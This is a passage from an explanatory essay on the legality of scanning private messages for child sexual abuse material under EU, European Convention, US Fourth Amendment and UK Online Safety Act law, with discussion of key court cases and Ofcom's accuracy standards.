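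Campaigners sometimes overstate the opinion of the Council's lawyers. EDRi's *Voluntary detection measures still on the table for the CSA Regulation* claims that every official analysis except the Commission's found that general orders violate fundamental rights, but the Council's lawyers wrote only of a serious risk. IViR, an Amsterdam research institute, is closer to EDRi's view. Its *Fundamental rights assessment of the framework for detection orders* concludes from the case law that indiscriminate analysis of confidential messages affects the essence of those rights.

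The European Commission's staff answered within three weeks in *Balancing the rights of children with users’ rights* (2023), a discussion paper that was not an official position. They argued that storing data creates a pool that the authorities can search later, while detection produces only a "hit" or "no hit". They read *Digital Rights Ireland* to mean that the essence of privacy is at stake only if somebody gains knowledge of the content. *Balancing the right to privacy*, by the child-rights organisation Terre des Hommes, makes a similar argument.

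The staff also considered the orders to be targeted, because each would cover one service for a limited time after an independent authority had weighed the case. They pointed out that the Court lets governments target places such as airports, which millions of innocent people pass through. Finally, they argued that "the content is the crime". Someone who shares an abuse image may commit the whole offence inside a message, whereas a burglar leaves evidence elsewhere.

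The "hit or no hit" argument answers the claim about the essence well, at least for a list of known images. It is much weaker for grooming, where software has to interpret ordinary conversations. DOTEurope's *Prevention and combating CSA* (2024), a legal opinion commissioned by the internet industry, also treats the distinction between known material, new material and grooming as crucial, because of doubts about accuracy.

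The airport comparison is less convincing, because travellers leave an airport after a few hours but may use the same messaging app for years. The staff also cited rulings that accept automatic filters against pirated and defamatory posts. In December 2025 the Court went further in *Russmedia*, requiring an online marketplace to check adverts for sensitive personal data before publishing them. But these cases concern published material, not private messages. Statewatch also noted that the Commission's paper does not address the undermining of encryption.

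The Court would therefore probably reject a general detection order as disproportionate. It might also find that the order violates the essence of a fundamental right, but this is less certain, particularly if the order covered only known images.

### A Telegram user in Russia

The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which is separate from the EU, applies the European Convention on Human Rights in 46 countries, including Britain. Its most important ruling on encryption arose from a 2017 order in which Russia's security service demanded information from the messaging company Telegram to decrypt the messages of six terrorism suspects. The suspects were using end-to-end encryption, and Telegram answered that it could comply only by weakening it for everybody.

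Anton Podchasov, a Telegram user who was not one of the six, challenged the order. In *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that the measure would affect all users, since Russia had offered no evidence against this, and ruled that the duty to decrypt was disproportionate. Russian law also made companies store everyone's messages for six months and gave the security service direct access to them. The court held that general access to content without sufficient safeguards impairs "the very essence" of the right to private life.

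The Russian order named its suspects, but the court still ruled against it because of its effect on everybody else's security. The same reasoning could apply to a scanner that is installed on every phone and runs only when a judge activates it.

However, a scanner does not need anyone's encryption keys, and the finding about the essence of the right depended partly on Russia's lack of safeguards. A European government could point to audited lists and independent courts as safeguards. In *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), the Strasbourg court also accepted that intelligence agencies may intercept communications in bulk if the safeguards are strong enough.

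Supporters of scanning can also cite *K.U. v. Finland* (2008). Someone had posted a sexual advert in the name of a 12-year-old boy, and Finnish law prevented the police from finding out who. The court ruled that Finland had failed to protect the boy. But the case was about identifying the person who posted a single advert, so it does not establish a duty to search everyone.

### If the company scans by choice

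The Charter binds governments and EU institutions, not private companies, but it can still limit voluntary scanning. Legislators had to lift the ban on monitoring private messages to allow such scanning, and judges can review whether they removed too much of users' protection. Users have not chosen the scanning, and the same software processes their messages whether a company decides to run it or a judge orders it.

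The European Commission's staff recognised this problem and warned that a strict reading of the case law could also affect the temporary regulation, which resembles the detection orders but has a less detailed legal framework. Under the regulation, a company can start scanning without a judge examining whether the scanning is necessary.

EDRi's *We say no to Big Tech mass snooping on our messages!* (2026), an open letter from February, cites the European Data Protection Supervisor's view that the temporary law lacks a proper legal basis. The law makes an exception to the ban on monitoring, but that exception does not necessarily supply the separate justification that data-protection law requires. According to the letter, Germany has told companies there that scanning messages would be illegal. A calculation error weakens the letter's argument on proportionality. The letter gives the illegal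 share of the items Microsoft scanned as 0.000002735%, but the correct figure is a hundred times higher.

Voluntary scanning is easier to defend than a legal duty to scan, because companies can stop and users can switch to a service that does not scan. That advantage shrinks if regulators pressure companies to scan. The EU Court does not appear to have ruled on the temporary regulation, although the first version took effect in 2021.

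### Why American companies may search

The Fourth Amendment restricts the US government but not private companies. In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), employees of a delivery company opened a damaged package, found white powder that turned out to be cocaine, and called federal agents. The Supreme Court ruled that the agents did not need a warrant to look at what the employees had already seen. This rule, known as the private-search doctrine, does not let the authorities go further than the private search did.

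An online service can scan its users' files and report what it finds. When defendants have claimed that a company was working for the police, courts have relied on the fact that companies must report abuse material but need not look for it.

Judges disagree about what a company has "seen" when only its software has matched a picture. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), AOL's filter had matched one of four pictures attached to an email. AOL sent the whole email to NCMEC, where an analyst opened it and looked at all four. Neil Gorsuch, then an appeals judge, wrote that NCMEC counted as part of the government or its agent, and that the analyst had searched further than AOL had. Ackerman still lost, because a later ruling found that NCMEC had acted in good faith.

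In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software had matched four of Wilson's pictures to ones its employees had seen before. Nobody at Google had opened Wilson's copies, but a police officer did, without a warrant. The federal appeals court for the western states ruled this an unlawful search and overturned the conviction. A year earlier, a California state court had reached the opposite conclusion about the same pictures and upheld Wilson's separate conviction for abusing a child.

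*Ackerman* and *Wilson* both limit what the authorities may open, but federal appeals courts in 2018 and 2020 let officers open matched pictures because a match made it almost certain what they would see. Another appeals court sided with *Wilson* in 2024 but admitted the evidence because the police had acted in good faith.

The police can comply with *Wilson* quite easily by using the match to get a warrant. Alternatively, a company employee can look at the picture first, as Apple's reviewers would have done under its 2021 plan. This review makes the picture easier to use in court, but it may also expose an innocent person's picture to a stranger. A phone that reported matches directly to the police would skip the review.

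### How a duty to scan could spoil the evidence

Suppose Congress required every messaging app to scan photos on the phone and report matches. A defendant could argue as follows:

1. **The company searched for the government.** In *Skinner* (1989), the Supreme Court applied the Fourth Amendment to private railways that tested their staff for drugs under federal rules. It did so even for tests that the rules only authorised, because the government had strongly encouraged them.
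2. **The search needed a warrant or an exception.** A judge can't issue a warrant for everybody's phone, since a warrant requires good grounds for searching a particular place. The Court accepted the railway tests because their purpose was safety. In 2001 it refused to extend that exception to a hospital that tested pregnant patients for cocaine and gave the results to the police.
3. **The court must exclude the evidence.** If no exception applies, prosecutors normally cannot use the picture. They may also lose whatever the police found because of it, such as thousands of other files on a laptop.

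An offender whom voluntary scanning would have caught could then go free. A law meant to find more abusers might therefore produce fewer convictions than the present system. The same problem could arise if West Virginia won its lawsuit and a court ordered Apple to search iCloud, because defendants could argue Apple was acting for the state.

Prosecutors would have two serious answers. Courts usually admit evidence if the police reasonably relied on a law that judges later found unconstitutional, so the first convictions might survive. Prosecutors could also cite the cases on drug-sniffing dogs to argue that a check that reveals only contraband is not a search.

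That second answer is weaker for a scanner on the phone than for one on a company's server. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), the Supreme Court ruled that police had conducted a search by attaching a tracking device to a suspect's car, because they had physically intruded on private property. A scanner that the state forces onto someone's phone looks similar, even if it finds only illegal pictures.

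### Section 121 in Britain

British judges cannot strike down an Act of Parliament, even if it violates human rights. But the communications regulator, Ofcom, must respect the European Convention on Human Rights when it uses its powers, so a company could rely on *Podchasov* to challenge an order to scan.

Section 121 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* lets Ofcom issue a "technology notice" if necessary and proportionate. According to Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology* (2026), a notice can require a service to use an accredited tool for up to three years to find child sexual exploitation and abuse (CSEA) content in public posts and private messages. The service must also make any design changes the tool needs to work effectively. For terrorism, a notice can cover only public content.

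The power over private messages is an exception, because Ofcom's ordinary codes of practice are not allowed to recommend automatic detection in private communications. *Ofcom's proactive technology measures* (Smith, 2025) contrasts the British Act with the EU's Digital Services Act, which prohibits general duties to monitor what users post.

Before requiring a tool, Ofcom must get an expert report, warn the company and consider its response. It must also weigh the risks to free expression, privacy and journalists' sources, and ask whether something less intrusive would work. Ofcom can instead order a company to make its best efforts to develop or obtain a suitable tool. The Act does not set out the same list of privacy questions for this kind of order, but the order must still be proportionate.

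In September 2023, shortly before the bill passed, the minister Lord Parkinson told the House of Lords that Ofcom could require scanning only where it was technically feasible. Some newspapers reported this as a retreat on encrypted messages, but the government said its policy had not changed. The Act does not make feasibility a condition for a notice. Ofcom has promised in its guidance to consider feasibility anyway, but it could revise that guidance.

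The accuracy standards are the main reason Ofcom has not used the power. Ofcom consulted on them from December 2024 to March 2025 and published its advice on 8 May 2026. The responsible minister must approve and publish the standards before Ofcom can accredit any tool. The minister does not appear to have approved them by early December, and Ofcom has announced no accredited tool.

Under Ofcom's advice, an auditor would examine a developer's evidence about a product's performance, robustness, fairness and maintenance. Ofcom dropped its earlier idea of testing the products independently. The National Crime Agency wanted the test data to contain a stated ratio of innocent to illegal content, but Ofcom decided not to require this or any common set of test pictures. It reasoned that it could not easily tell whether developers had run such tests honestly.

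This leaves a serious gap, because high precision on a test set full of illegal pictures does not carry over to ordinary messages. Ofcom acknowledges that detectors mostly scan innocent content. It could assess a tool's likely errors on a particular service before issuing a notice, but without a common test it would struggle to compare products. Ofcom also leaves the risks to end-to-end encryption until that later stage. Accreditation would therefore not show that a tool is safe to build into WhatsApp.

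### When the result never leaves the phone

Most of these rules come from cases in which somebody collected, opened or handed over data. They are hard to apply to a phone that checks a message, warns its owner and deletes the analysis. An American court might find that no search took place, because no official has learned anything. Privacy would hardly suffer under the Commission staff's test, because nobody has gained knowledge of the content. The Council of the European Union's lawyers treat automatic screening as an intrusion whatever happens to the data afterwards, but they were discussing scanners that could identify a user later.

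EU law generally requires companies to get consent before storing information on a user's phone or gaining access to information already there, unless this is strictly necessary for a service the user requested. Legislators wrote the rule with tracking software and cookies in mind. It is unclear whether a company "gains access" to a photo when its software examines the photo but the company never receives the result.

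Blocking raises a different problem, because it restricts people even if nobody learns what they tried to send. Free-expression law addresses this problem better than privacy law does, and Smith points out that it requires legal duties to detect and block content to be sufficiently clear. In June 2025 the US Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires age checks on pornography sites. A filter like the one Britain plans for nude images would go much further, since it would also cover private pictures that adults send to each other.

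Some courts already consider what a system could do as well as what it has done. In *Podchasov*, the judges relied on the law permitting access, without evidence that anyone had read the applicant's messages. In *Ambriz v. Google* (2025), a federal judge in California let a wiretapping lawsuit over AI analysis of customer-service calls continue because Google allegedly could use the calls for its own purposes. Neither case involved analysis that stayed on the user's phone. A test based on capability alone might cover even on-device spelling correction, because any company that can update its software could start collecting the results.

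A more precise test would be Knodel and colleagues' strict definition of end-to-end encryption, under which outsiders learn nothing about a message's content. A law based on this definition would permit a warning that only the user sees but prohibit even a one-word report to the company. It would not restrict a filter that silently blocks pictures, and it would apply to a harmless scanner only after an update made it send something.
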